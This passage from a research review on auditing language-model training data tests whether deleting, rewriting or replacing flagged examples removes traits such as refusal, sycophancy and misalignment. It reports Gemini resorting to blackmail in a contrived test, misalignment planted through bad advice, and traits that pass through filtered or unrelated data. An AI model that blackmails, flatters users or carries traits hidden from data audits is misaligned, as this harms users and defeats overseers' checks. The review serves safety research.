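Refusal was the main exception. Deleting the examples that the probe or the judge ranked highest reduced it more than random deletion did, and the probe was much cheaper to run. The researchers also tested whether adding flagged examples would bring refusal back. A model trained only on coding problems did not learn to refuse more. When they added the top 25% of the examples that the probe or the judge had flagged for refusal, refusal returned and was higher than in the model trained without the top 10%. This is better evidence than deletion alone because it shows that the flagged examples can produce the trait.

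### Training on code and removing bold type

The coding-only model helps explain why the other deletions failed. It learned the remaining behaviours too, although it used bold type and validated feelings less than the model trained on the full sample. Training only on reasoning and science problems had a similar effect. If coding problems alone can make a model present both sides of a political question, deleting the political examples can't prevent it.

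Rosser and Lee also tried editing the data. Bold type is easy to find because Markdown marks it with double asterisks, so they stripped the asterisks from the training examples and retrained. The share of answers with bold type did not fall.

This finding is less certain than the others. One commenter on the post ran a quick replication with Claude's help and found that removing bold type from the right data did reduce the model's use of it. As the commenter understood it, the original experiment edited only the coding data. The replication's model already used bold type in 69% of its answers before SFT, compared with 29% in the original, possibly because the questions were different. This matters a lot because SFT raised the original rate from 29% to 96%, but accounts for much less of the bold type in a model that starts at 69%. The commenter also warned that the replication could be flawed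 in subtle ways.

### Did SFT teach the behaviours at all?

The starting checkpoint had already been through mid-training, a late stage of pre-training that used 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code, instructions and reasoning. Some of that text came from a dataset that the SFT data also draws on. Rosser and Lee therefore repeated some of the experiments starting from the checkpoint before mid-training, and trained four times as long.

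Deletion worked somewhat better from the earlier checkpoint, especially deletion of the top 10% of examples for validating feelings. However, the models that showed less of a behaviour were often worse assistants overall, so part of the improvement may not be specific to the trait. Training only on narrow subjects also reproduced the behaviours less fully than it had from the later checkpoint. Both results suggest that the choice of starting checkpoint explains some of the failures.

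They also checked whether the behaviours had really changed during SFT. A model that hasn't learned to act as an assistant often doesn't stick to the question, so it scores low on almost any assistant behaviour. Only 14.5% of answers were usable as assistant replies before SFT, compared with 49% after training on the sample. Counting only usable answers narrowed the gap between the two models for every behaviour. Starting the model's reasoning with the word "Okay" did not make refusals more common, but it also narrowed the gap for other behaviours. The gap closed completely for some behaviours, but a clear difference remained for bold type, refusals and validating feelings.

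For several of the seven behaviours, then, the SFT data had taught little for an audit to find. Auditors can check for this before they rank anything, by comparing the trait in usable answers from both checkpoints. But weak teaching doesn't explain every failure, because SFT seems to have taught both refusals and validating feelings, and of the two, deletion worked only for refusals.

### The positive control

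The failures could be due to bad rankings. To test this, Rosser and Lee ran the same four methods on their mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary conversations, and each method deleted 6,000 examples. Training on the ordinary conversations alone does not make a model misaligned.

| Deletion method | Misaligned answers | Risky examples deleted |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 18.72% | 0 |
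| Random | 13.94% | 3,019 |
| EK-FAC | 12.15% | 4,249 |
| Activation shift | 6.14% | 4,058 |
| Probe | 2.65% | 4,583 |
| LLM judge | 0% | 5,837 |

The judge, the probe and the activation shifts all clearly beat random deletion. The judge's prompt differed from the one in the main experiment only in its description of the behaviour, so the judge's failure on broad habits was not due to a generally useless prompt. But this task was easier, because half of the data was bad and a reader could recognise the bad half.

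EK-FAC's lead over random deletion was 1.8 percentage points, which is too small to mean much. The test used 100 answers to each of eight questions, so the standard error of the difference between two models is about 1.7 points.

Filtering with EK-FAC also removed more of the risky examples than filtering with activation shifts did, yet it left twice as much misalignment. Perhaps the activation shifts found the more harmful examples, or perhaps training runs vary a lot. The table doesn't show how much each figure would change if someone repeated the training. Retraining already took most of the project's time and money.

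*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* reports better results for EK-FAC, with 12 training runs for each deletion. Fine-tuning OLMo 3 7B on wrong career advice made about 45% of its answers misaligned. Deleting 20% of the examples at random barely changed this. Deleting the 20% that EK-FAC ranked most influential lowered it to about 40%, and deleting the 20% ranked least influential raised it to almost 55%. The ranking clearly contained information about the effect of training, but even the best deletion left most of the misalignment. All the examples were bad advice, and training on a random 5% of them produced about as much misalignment as training on the full set.

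The same researchers also mixed good and bad advice in equal parts, which is close to Rosser and Lee's control. The WildGuard classifier scored a random bad example above a random good one more than 99.9% of the time, compared with 92% for EK-FAC. But deleting examples by EK-FAC score changed the misalignment rate at least as much as deleting them by WildGuard score. An auditor therefore can't choose between methods just by counting how many known bad examples each one finds.

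EK-FAC may have done better here because *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, unlike Rosser and Lee, sampled ten answers to each question and weighted their gradients by how misaligned each answer was relative to the average for that question. This mostly cancelled out whatever the answers had in common, such as their subject. Nobody has tested whether the same weighting would have made EK-FAC work in Rosser and Lee's control.

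### Comparing the two designs

The two studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Goodfire | Rosser and Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Training stage | DPO | SFT |
| Model | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 3 7B |
| Training | Full dataset of 378,000 pairs | Low-rank adapter on a 1% sample, about 25,000 examples |
| Trait | One narrow behaviour | Seven mostly broad behaviours |
| Share deleted | Up to 8% | 10% or 25% |
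| Test | 12,000 answers to 120 prompts | 100 answers per behaviour |

DPO makes the audit easier in one respect, because comparing each chosen response with the rejected one removes much of the effect of the topic. Rosser and Lee's probe scored each example without subtracting the model's own answer to the prompt, so the topic could distort its ranking. But this can't fully explain why the probe failed on the broad behaviours, because their LLM judge failed on them too.

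The small sample may have mattered for rare subsets, because a subset that makes up 0.1% of the data would have only about 25 examples in a sample of 25,000. It is probably less of a problem for broad values. In *Where do LLM values come from*, activations from 1% of a dataset predicted which values would change about as well as activations from all of it. The effect of using an adapter is harder to judge. Half of the adapted model's answers were still unusable, compared with 2% for the official OLMo 3 model, so some results might change after full training.

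The tests also differ less in size than they appear to, because Goodfire's 12,000 answers came from only 120 prompts, and answers to the same prompt tend to be alike. Still, 100 answers can reveal only large effects. If a behaviour appears in half of them, the standard error is five percentage points. Rosser and Lee could therefore have missed modest improvements over random deletion, but probably not one as large as 63%.

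The breadth of a trait does not seem to fully explain whether deleting the flagged data removes it. A habit such as presenting both sides can come from many kinds of example, while complying with a particular form of harmful request seems more likely to come from a few. But Bhalla and colleagues, who also used DPO on a full dataset, targeted narrow behaviours, including one kind of fan fiction, and deleting the flagged pairs mostly failed, so a narrow behaviour can evidently have broad causes.

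The successes also both concern refusals. Goodfire reduced compliance with harmful requests, and refusing such requests was the one behaviour that Rosser and Lee could clearly remove. Their results therefore conflict less than their headlines suggest. Together they are good evidence that deleting data can change when a model refuses, at both stages of training. They give much less reason to expect deletion to work on other traits that arise naturally. Neither study varied the stage, the sample and the breadth of the trait separately.

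### Deleting, rewriting and replacing

Deletion doesn't always work for refusals either. Luo and colleagues used EK-FAC to estimate which 2.5% of OLMo 2 7B's SFT examples contribute most to refusing harmful requests. They changed those examples in four ways and made the same changes to random examples. The table shows the retrained models' safety scores on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Without any changes, the score was 0.841.

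| Change to the examples | Chosen by influence | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Given double weight | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Response rewritten to refuse | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Response rewritten to comply | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Deleting the flagged examples weakened refusals less than deleting random ones did, and doubling the weight of the flagged examples made the model slightly less safe. Rewriting the responses to comply had a far larger effect, and the choice of examples mattered. The choice mattered less on another benchmark of harmful requests, where rewriting random examples did almost as much damage (0.346) as rewriting the flagged ones (0.334).

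Luo and colleagues also compared influence with activations for a different trait, declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They chose one set of examples by influence and another by projection onto a direction for unanswerable questions. Rewriting the responses to answer anyway weakened the trait by a similar amount with either set. When they instead rewrote the responses to decline, the set chosen by projection strengthened the trait much less, probably because many of its examples declined already. These results are encouraging for an auditor who wants to remove a trait, because projection takes less compute than gradient-based influence and worked about as well once the intervention was strong enough.

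Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* compares deletion with replacement more directly. The researchers studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash. It sometimes doubts that the year is 2026 when a document has that date, it sometimes resorts to blackmail in a contrived test scenario, and it expresses negative emotion when users repeatedly tell it that it is wrong. They trained the base model on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's SFT data, with responses from either a larger Gemini model or the original dataset. The date confusion and blackmail appeared with Gemini's responses but were much weaker or absent with OLMo's. The choice of responses made little difference to negative emotion, so they examined only the other two traits further.

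An LLM judge then picked out the 734 prompts whose responses mentioned a date and the 540 whose responses involved role-play. Replacing Gemini's responses with OLMo's for only the date prompts removed the confusion about dates, and doing so for only the role-play prompts removed the blackmail. Using Gemini's responses for just one of these sets, and OLMo's for all other prompts, was enough to produce the corresponding trait. But when the researchers dropped these prompts and kept Gemini's responses to the rest, the traits hardly changed.

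An audit that only deleted examples would have found neither group responsible for the traits, although the responses in both groups largely controlled them. When a group is deleted, the model can generalize from similar examples elsewhere in the dataset. Replacement examples reduce this effect because they show the model what to do instead. Google DeepMind chose the groups by guessing which subjects might matter, so the experiment doesn't show that an audit using activations would have found them.

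Blackmail was also easier to produce than to trace to particular training examples. Using Gemini's responses for 89 safety prompts, less than 1% of the data, increased blackmail even though all other responses came from the OLMo dataset. Several different groups of examples could apparently teach the trait, so finding one group would not rule out others.

Filtering can fail even when it happens during training. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested a method in which a student model learns from its own answers under the guidance of a misaligned teacher model. Before the student could learn from the answers, an LLM judge discarded the 15% to 20% that it judged misaligned or incoherent. The student based on Llama gave misaligned answers 39.6% of the time with the filter and 39.3% without it, and the differences for students based on Qwen and OLMo were similarly small.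 The teacher's guidance on the remaining answers was enough to transmit the misalignment, even though those answers looked acceptable.

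## Why do audits work better on planted traits?

Rosser and Lee could filter out misalignment that they had planted, but not most of the habits OLMo 3 had picked up from ordinary training data. Researchers often test auditing methods on models with planted traits, called model organisms, because they know in advance what the audit should find. If planting a trait makes it easier to find, success on model organisms is weak evidence that a method will work on an ordinary dataset.

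### Traces of narrow training

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) examined 33 models, each fine-tuned on a single narrow subject. Twenty had learned false facts, such as ones about baking cakes. Six had each learned one kind of bad advice and become misaligned more broadly, six gave clues to a secret word in a guessing game, and one had learned a preference for cats.

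The researchers ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through each model before and after fine-tuning, without using the training data, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. The texts were unrelated to the planted traits, but the average difference reflected those traits. When the researchers added this difference to a model's activations, the model wrote text that resembled its training data. For example, the model trained on risky financial advice wrote about high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

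Minder and colleagues then gave GPT-5 these results and had it work out what each model had been trained to do. With five test prompts of its own, it got the general idea for 91% of the models, compared with only 39% when it had 50 test prompts but no activation differences. Ordinary chat training, by contrast, left almost no readable traces.

Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting. Every example in a narrow dataset shares a subject, so the model can reduce its loss by representing that subject all the time, whatever the text is about. To test this, they removed the part of the change that lies along the average difference. If u is that difference scaled to length 1, the edited activations are

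h′ = h_after − [ u · (h_after − h_before) ] u

This edit raised the loss on the fine-tuning data in all three models tested. It lowered the loss on ordinary text in two of the three, as the overfitting explanation predicts.

Mixing unrelated web text into the training data weakened the traces. One web text for every ten training examples had a substantial effect, and with equal amounts, GPT-5's descriptions no longer averaged more than 2 out of 5. The web texts probably weaken the traces mainly by penalising the model for representing the subject where it doesn't belong, rather than by diluting the data, since one text for every ten examples dilutes it by only 9%. In one model, however, the mixing also weakened the false beliefs themselves, so part of the trace may have disappeared because the trait was weaker.

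### Planting the same trait in different ways

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the planting method matters. They planted three harmless quirks in models of about a billion parameters, using seven techniques for each quirk. The quirks were believing false facts about cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions.

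The most realistic technique, integrated DPO, adds examples of the quirk to OLMo 2's preference data and repeats the original DPO stage. Less than 2.5% of the data shows the quirk. The other six techniques add a separate training stage afterwards, using preference pairs, example conversations or synthetic documents, each with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. The full collection has 61 such models, plus 96 student models that learned a quirk by imitating another model's answers.

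A trait that appears more often is easier to find, so the researchers adjusted the training until all versions of a quirk appeared at similar rates. They then tried to identify the quirks with several methods, including an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The table shows how often the oracle's answers revealed the quirk.

| How the model acquired the quirk | Average accuracy |
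|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO only | 10.8% |
| Imitating a model trained on example conversations | 28.9% |
| Imitating a model trained on synthetic documents | 21.7% |
| Imitating a model given a separate DPO stage | 6.0% |
| Imitating an integrated DPO model | 4.8% |

The quirk was much harder to find when it came from a realistic training stage, even though the model showed it about as often. The ranking of the techniques varied from quirk to quirk and between the two base models. When the researchers regenerated the submarine data in a different way, the quirk generally became harder to find at the same strength.

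These results only partly agree with those of Minder and colleagues. In eight comparisons with the activation oracle, mixing in unrelated data made the quirk harder to find twice, easier twice, and made little difference four times. Holding the strength of the quirk constant may explain some of the disagreement, but not all of it, because two of the models that Minder and colleagues tested kept most of their false beliefs while their traces faded.

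Szablewski and colleagues used small models and harmless quirks, and they changed only the DPO stage. They looked for the quirks in the models, but searching the data for the altered pairs would test a dataset audit more directly. Still, Goodfire's probe and Rosser and Lee's activation shifts both rely on differences between checkpoints, so strong traces probably help dataset audits too. Planted examples also tend to resemble one another, because one model often writes them all from the same instruction. Bhalla and colleagues built their trait directions from text by the same model that had written the planted examples.

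### Why might a trait survive filtering?

Weak traces in the activations can't fully explain the failures on natural traits, because Rosser and Lee's LLM judge read only the text and failed on the same traits as the methods that used activations. Something about how models learn these traits must also make them hard to remove.

One possibility is that the trait was already present before fine-tuning. Deleting fine-tuning data can't remove a habit that came from pre-training.

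Another explanation is that fine-tuning selects a character. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. If the assistant character that best fits the training data also tends to present both sides of a question, the model may acquire that habit from examples that don't show it.

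The trait may also be spread thinly over the dataset, with thousands of examples that each show it too mildly for a judge or a probe to flag.

| Explanation | Prediction | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Present before fine-tuning | The trait remains even if another model writes all the responses | Replace every response and retrain |
| Selected with a persona | Data on unrelated subjects produces the trait, along with the persona's other traits | Train on one narrow subject and measure several traits |
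| Spread thinly | The trait weakens as more data is removed, whichever examples are chosen | Compare ranked and random deletions of several sizes |

A simple model of persona selection shows why deletion might fail where replacement succeeds. Let P be a persona with the trait and Q one without it. If training weighed the evidence for each persona exactly, the log-odds of P over Q would be

log-odds = log( prior odds ) + Σ log( p(y_i | x_i, P) / p(y_i | x_i, Q) )

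where the sum runs over the training examples. Suppose the prior odds are even and the dataset has 10,000 examples. The 700 that clearly show the trait each add 0.01 to the sum, and the other 9,300 each add 0.001. The total is 16.3. Deleting the 700 leaves 9.3, which still favours P by about 11,000 to 1. Replacing them with responses that each subtract 0.02 brings the total to −4.7, which favours Q by about 110 to 1.

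This calculation simplifies how evidence affects real training. It would also look much the same for a signal spread thinly over the data, so a failed deletion can't distinguish that explanation from persona selection. Checking whether traits change together is a better test. A change of persona should affect several traits at once, while a thin signal for one trait need not affect the others.

### Testing the explanations on Gemini

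In *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team first narrowed down which training stage drives those properties. The team applied only SFT to the pre-trained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the released models, which had also been through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The two versions of each model behaved very similarly on tests of whether they refused harmless requests, answered harmful ones or cheated at programming tasks.

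So the later stages probably contribute little to these traits in Gemini. The team does not extend this conclusion to other model families. The comparison also doesn't separate the contribution of pre-training from that of SFT, as a reader of the post pointed out.

The team's filtering experiments help separate the two. Gemini's date confusion and blackmail depended mostly on which model had written the training responses, so pre-training alone did not determine them. When Google DeepMind repeated the experiment with responses from two more models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, the trained model's traits again tended to follow those of the model that had written the training responses.

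Pre-training is a more plausible source for the third trait, negative emotion, which hardly depended on who wrote the responses. When the team trained both Gemini's and OLMo's base models on OLMo's data, the Gemini model showed significantly more negative emotion. OLMo's data may contain few users who keep rejecting the model's answers, in which case each model would respond to them as it had learned to in pre-training. But the trait was weaker with OLMo's prompts than with Gemini's own, so SFT still had some effect.

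The three traits responded differently to the same changes. Date confusion depended mainly on responses that mentioned dates, while almost every change the team tried affected blackmail. This is evidence against a single "Gemini persona" that carries all three traits. If personas are involved, they must be less unified than that.

The team also replaced random shares of Gemini's responses with OLMo's. Date confusion fell smoothly as the share grew, which they treat as mild evidence for persona selection. But replacing a random half of the responses also replaces about half of those that mention dates, so date confusion could fall just as smoothly if only those responses mattered. A more informative experiment would keep all the responses that mention dates and replace increasing shares of the rest.

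When the team deleted the date responses, the confusion remained, so the model presumably learned it from Gemini's other responses. Google DeepMind can't tell whether the model picked up a persona from them or milder versions of the same behaviour. One way to find out would be to lower the judge's threshold step by step and delete the milder examples too. If the trait remained after the team had deleted every example the judge rated as even faintly related, the persona explanation would become more likely.

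### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A thinly spread signal might have no visible connection to the trait. Subliminal learning is the clearest example. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026), training on number lists from a model that preferred owls raised how often another model chose owls from 12% to more than 60%. Training on a misaligned model's worked solutions to school mathematics problems also passed on misalignment, although the researchers had filtered out wrong answers and any signs of misalignment. About 8% of the trained model's answers to neutral questions were misaligned, compared with less than 1% for controls.

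Cloud and colleagues prove that this can happen in any neural network when the teacher and the student start from the same parameters. The idea is easiest to see for a student that minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Let Δ be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait, and J the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs on some text with respect to its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. One small step of imitation moves the student's parameters by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

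Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖²

which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the text is about. Usually it moves the student towards it. The result doesn't show how large the effect will be, and it requires a shared starting point. In the experiments, traits passed reliably only between models with the same or closely matched base models.

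The effect may also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that in open models it depends on the size of the low-rank adapter and disappears when training updates all the parameters. It also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Before training, one Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when given the system prompt used in training, and in 12.9% when given none. Nief and colleagues could not inspect OpenAI's fine-tuning procedure, so their conclusion may not apply to the GPT models in which the effect is most reliable.

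Subliminal learning in this strict sense is a poor explanation for the traits that survived filtering in Gemini, because the model that learned from the responses had different starting parameters from the model that wrote them. It is also unlikely to explain OLMo 3's habits, since models from other developers wrote its reasoning data.

However, a trait may not always need shared parameters to pass between models. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that a planted trait survived data filtering and passed between model families. It recommends auditing the trained model as well as its data.

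Planted traits are therefore not always easy to find by reading the data, though they may still be easy to find in the model. Minder and colleagues examined a model with a preference for cats that had been trained only on numbers. GPT-5 identified the preference from the activation differences without querying the model.

### Odd behaviours with identifiable sources

Some natural traits do come from a small, recognisable part of the data. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied Tülu 3, an open model whose SFT data combines many datasets with different purposes. They argue that each of these "chunks" can teach accidental associations along with the intended lesson.

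The tracing tool, TURF, uses the training data and not the model's activations. A language model first writes ten short descriptions of each prompt and ten of each response. When the trained model gives an odd answer, TURF identifies what is wrong with it and finds the 1,000 response descriptions most similar to that flaw. It then looks at the prompts for those responses and finds the most common features that also appear in the prompt that caused the odd answer.

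For example, Tülu 3 sometimes writes code when a user asks an ordinary question in formal language. TURF traced this to coding datasets with unusually formal prompts. One coding dataset contains 85% of the about 2,000 uses of "elucidate" in the training data. Tülu 3 also sometimes claims that its own developer, Ai2, made other companies' models. Only 220 of the 940,000 prompts are about its identity, but they were apparently enough to make it overgeneralise.

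These matches are only correlations, so Murray and colleagues retrained models to test two of their explanations. One explanation concerned a dataset of about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to contradict users when they are wrong. About 250 of these prompts ask when someone invented something they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. After training, the model also denied true claims in this format, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

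Removing the 250 false-invention examples made the model less likely to deny true claims, and so did adding questions about real inventions with correct answers. In every version, the model still rejected more than 90% of the false claims. Leaving out the rest of the dataset also reduced these denials, so the 250 examples were not the only influence. But they make up less than 0.03% of the SFT data, and changing them clearly affected a trait that nobody had planted.

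The other test concerned the phrase "I hope it is correct", which Tülu 3 often adds to its solutions to two-part mathematics problems. More than 100,000 training examples contain this pattern. When the researchers removed the phrase from all of them, the retrained model never used it, which rules out pre-training as the source. When they varied the number of examples with and without the phrase, how often the model used it changed predictably.

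This is good evidence that a trait doesn't have to be planted for an audit to work. However, both behaviours resemble planted traits more than broad habits such as presenting both sides, in that each has a clear trigger and a distinctive response and comes largely from an identifiable group of examples. Murray and colleagues also don't report how often TURF's explanations are wrong. They found similar oddities in commercial models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 denying that 5 + 8 = 13, but outsiders can't trace the cause because their training data isn't public.

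Auditors can easily miss a trait even when its source is identifiable. Tülu 3 denied true inventions much less often when the question followed an earlier exchange, even if that exchange showed the model contradicting a user. An auditor who tests a retrained model in longer conversations could therefore conclude that the trait is gone when the model would still show it if asked a single question.

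## Which training data makes a model sycophantic?

The usual answer is preference data. When people compare two responses, they often choose the one that agrees with them, and training on those choices teaches the model to agree. The best-known evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), in which Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in several commercial assistants. They also found that a response was more likely to be preferred if it matched the user's beliefs, even after they accounted for truthfulness and other qualities.

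In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users too much. The company said the flattery came from giving too much weight to short-term feedback. This explanation fits the usual account, but outsiders can't check it because OpenAI hasn't published the training data or the checkpoints.

### How preference training can amplify agreement

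Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when preference training makes a model more sycophantic. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a reward model on preference pairs and then trains the chatbot to earn a high reward. Under ideal conditions, the trained model is a reweighted version of the starting model:

π_new(y|x) ∝ π_start(y|x) · exp( k · r(x, y) )

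Here r is the reward, and k measures how strongly training optimises for it. DPO is designed to reach the same solution without a separate reward model, and k corresponds to 1/β in its formula.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees with it in 30% of its answers. If agreeing answers get one point more reward than corrections, training with k = 1 raises agreement to 54%, and k = 2 raises it to 76%. If corrections get the higher reward instead, k = 1 lowers agreement to 14%. A starting model that agreed only 1% of the time would reach 2.7% with k = 1, so this kind of training mostly amplifies sycophancy the model already shows.

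In this theory, the reward gap comes from pairs in which one response agrees with the false belief and the other corrects it. The reward model fits the log-odds of each preference, so the gap depends on the average log-odds, not just on how often agreement wins. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer agreement in each of nine such pairs, and 99% prefer the correction in the tenth. Agreement gets 54% of the votes overall, but its average log-odds are about −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction. This result assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can fit it exactly.

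Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score answers that agree with a user's error above answers that correct it. They took factual questions to which a user had added a wrong suggestion or an objection, then generated and scored 64 agreeing answers and 64 correcting answers for each question. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

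They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answer was sycophantic more often on questions where the reward favoured agreement and less often on the others. Preference training could therefore raise or lower a model's overall sycophancy, depending on which questions people ask it.

The theory is harder to apply to OLMo 3's preference data. Hardly any of the preference pairs contain a user who pushes back, yet Blank and colleagues found that training on them made the model abandon correct answers more often. The model apparently generalised from pairs on other subjects, and an auditor who looked only for agreement and correction would have missed those pairs.

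Shapira and colleagues also suggest that labels are more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt chooses between the responses, as in HH-RLHF, because that person may share the misconception. They did not test this, but an auditor can often learn from the documentation who labelled the data.

### Sycophancy at every checkpoint

Yang and colleagues argue that preference training is not the main cause of sycophancy. They tested three model families whose developers release checkpoints from each stage of training: SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic answers on their three tests, which cover giving in to pushback, siding with the user's opinions and flattering the user's self-image.

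| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Pushback | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Pushback | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
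| Self-image | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Self-image | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Self-image | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine comparisons, the SFT checkpoint scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained model. Preference training raised the score in only four of them, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the usual account, that models become sycophantic only through preference training.

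The case that SFT makes models sycophantic is strongest for flattery of the user's self-image. After SFT, the three models emotionally validated the user in 65% to 84% of their answers to open-ended requests for advice, compared with 19% of answers written by people.

The 92% figure overstates SFT's role, however, because the base models already scored high. Tülu 3's base model scored 72.1% on the opinion test, where 50% is neutral. Its score was 78% of the preference-trained model's, so the SFT checkpoint would have reached 78% even if SFT had changed nothing. SFT contributed 12.7 points of the roughly 20-point rise from the base model to the preference-trained model, and DPO contributed 7.2.

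Preference training also affected model families differently. It raised all three of OLMo 3's scores, only the opinion score for Tülu 3, and none of SmolLM3's. The details of the data and training may therefore matter more than the name of the stage. OLMo 3's largest rise on the opinion test came later, when reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers raised its score by 11.7 points, which neither account would predict.

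Combined scores can hide large changes in opposite directions. One part of the self-image test uses online posts by people whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong. After DPO, OLMo 3 validated these writers in 88% of its answers, up from 74%, and avoided direct guidance in 84%, up from 66%. But it accepted the writer's framing in 71%, down from 88%. The self-image score in the table includes only the change in validation.

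### Two kinds of giving in

Researchers disagree about whether sycophancy comes from pre-training, SFT or preference training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar et al., 2026) argues that part of the disagreement comes from measuring two different behaviours: deferring to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B", and dropping an answer the model has already given because the user objects.

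They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 checkpoints from five model families. For claims in the prompt, they measured how far the model's own answer was ahead of the suggested one, and how much of that lead the claim removed:

lead = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

push = lead without the claim − lead with the claim

The model switches to the suggested answer only if the claim pushes it toward that answer by at least as much as its original answer leads without the claim. Suppose a base model's lead is 1 and a claim pushes it by 1.5. The model switches. After post-training, the lead is 6 and the same claim pushes it by 3, so the model keeps its answer even though the claim moves it twice as much. An auditor who counted only changed answers would conclude that post-training had made the model less sycophantic.

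Post-training made the models much firmer, multiplying the typical lead of their top answer over the second-best by 2 to 20. But the base models already gave more weight to some sources than others, such as a professor over a stranger who is usually wrong. In ten such comparisons, repeated across model families and datasets, the same claim had more effect on both the base model and its final version in 196 of 200 cases. Models therefore seem to learn to defer to claims in the prompt during pre-training.

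When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers, especially those they held firmly. Every post-trained checkpoint, starting with SFT, abandoned correct answers more often than its base model did, however firmly it had held them. DPO then made Tülu 3 give in less often and OLMo 2 more often. In Yang and colleagues' test, DPO similarly lowered Tülu 3's pushback score and raised OLMo 3's.

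The base models' high pushback scores in the table don't necessarily contradict this, because Yang and colleagues' test probably mixes the two behaviours. They always named a wrong answer when they challenged the model, and often supported it with invented expertise or citations. Half of their challenges also came before the question, where a challenge works like a claim in the prompt.

The same difference may explain why DPO had a much larger effect on OLMo 3 in Blank and colleagues' test than in Yang and colleagues'. Blank and colleagues mostly expressed doubt. Naming an alternative is a much stronger trigger, and in Yao and colleagues' tests it made every post-trained checkpoint of OLMo 2 change even its firmest answers. A test with a trigger that strong is unlikely to detect that a model has become more sensitive to mere doubt.

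Yao and colleagues did not examine any training data. They also considered only the letter the model chose, so models that reason before answering could behave differently. Their results still give an auditor a reason to treat dropping an answer under pressure separately from trusting a professor's wrong claim. An auditor should start with the post-training data when trying to explain the first behaviour, but may find nothing there to remove when trying to explain the second.

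### Scoring the training data

To find out which data might be responsible, Yang and colleagues projected samples from every stage onto a sycophancy direction. They built the direction from 450 multiple-choice questions in which a user describes their background and views. For each question, they compared the model's activations on the letter of the answer that matched the user's view with its activations on the letter of the other answer.

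The table shows the results for each model's final checkpoint. A score of zero is the average across all the text scored for that model, including pre-training text, so scores aren't comparable between models. The number of examples includes repetitions during training.

| Model | Average score, SFT data | Average score, preference data | SFT examples per preference pair | Average chosen score minus rejected score |
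|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 43 | 0.025 |
| OLMo 3 | 0.052 | 0.066 | 17 | 0.020 |
| Tülu 3 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 7 | 0.021 |

SFT and preference data had similar average scores for SmolLM3, while preference data scored higher for OLMo 3 and lower for Tülu 3. The preference averages cover only the chosen responses. In all three families, the four datasets with the highest averages were SFT datasets. Yang and colleagues conclude that models probably get most of their exposure to sycophancy during SFT, but they did not test this by removing data and retraining a model.

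The top-four result is weaker than it sounds, because there were many more SFT datasets than groups of preference data. OLMo 3 had 22 SFT datasets and only 4 groups of preference pairs. If these 26 were ranked at random, the top four would all be SFT datasets 49% of the time, compared with 69% for SmolLM3 and 26% for Tülu 3. Large mixed groups are also less likely to have extreme averages than small, specialised datasets.

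### Does the direction measure sycophancy?

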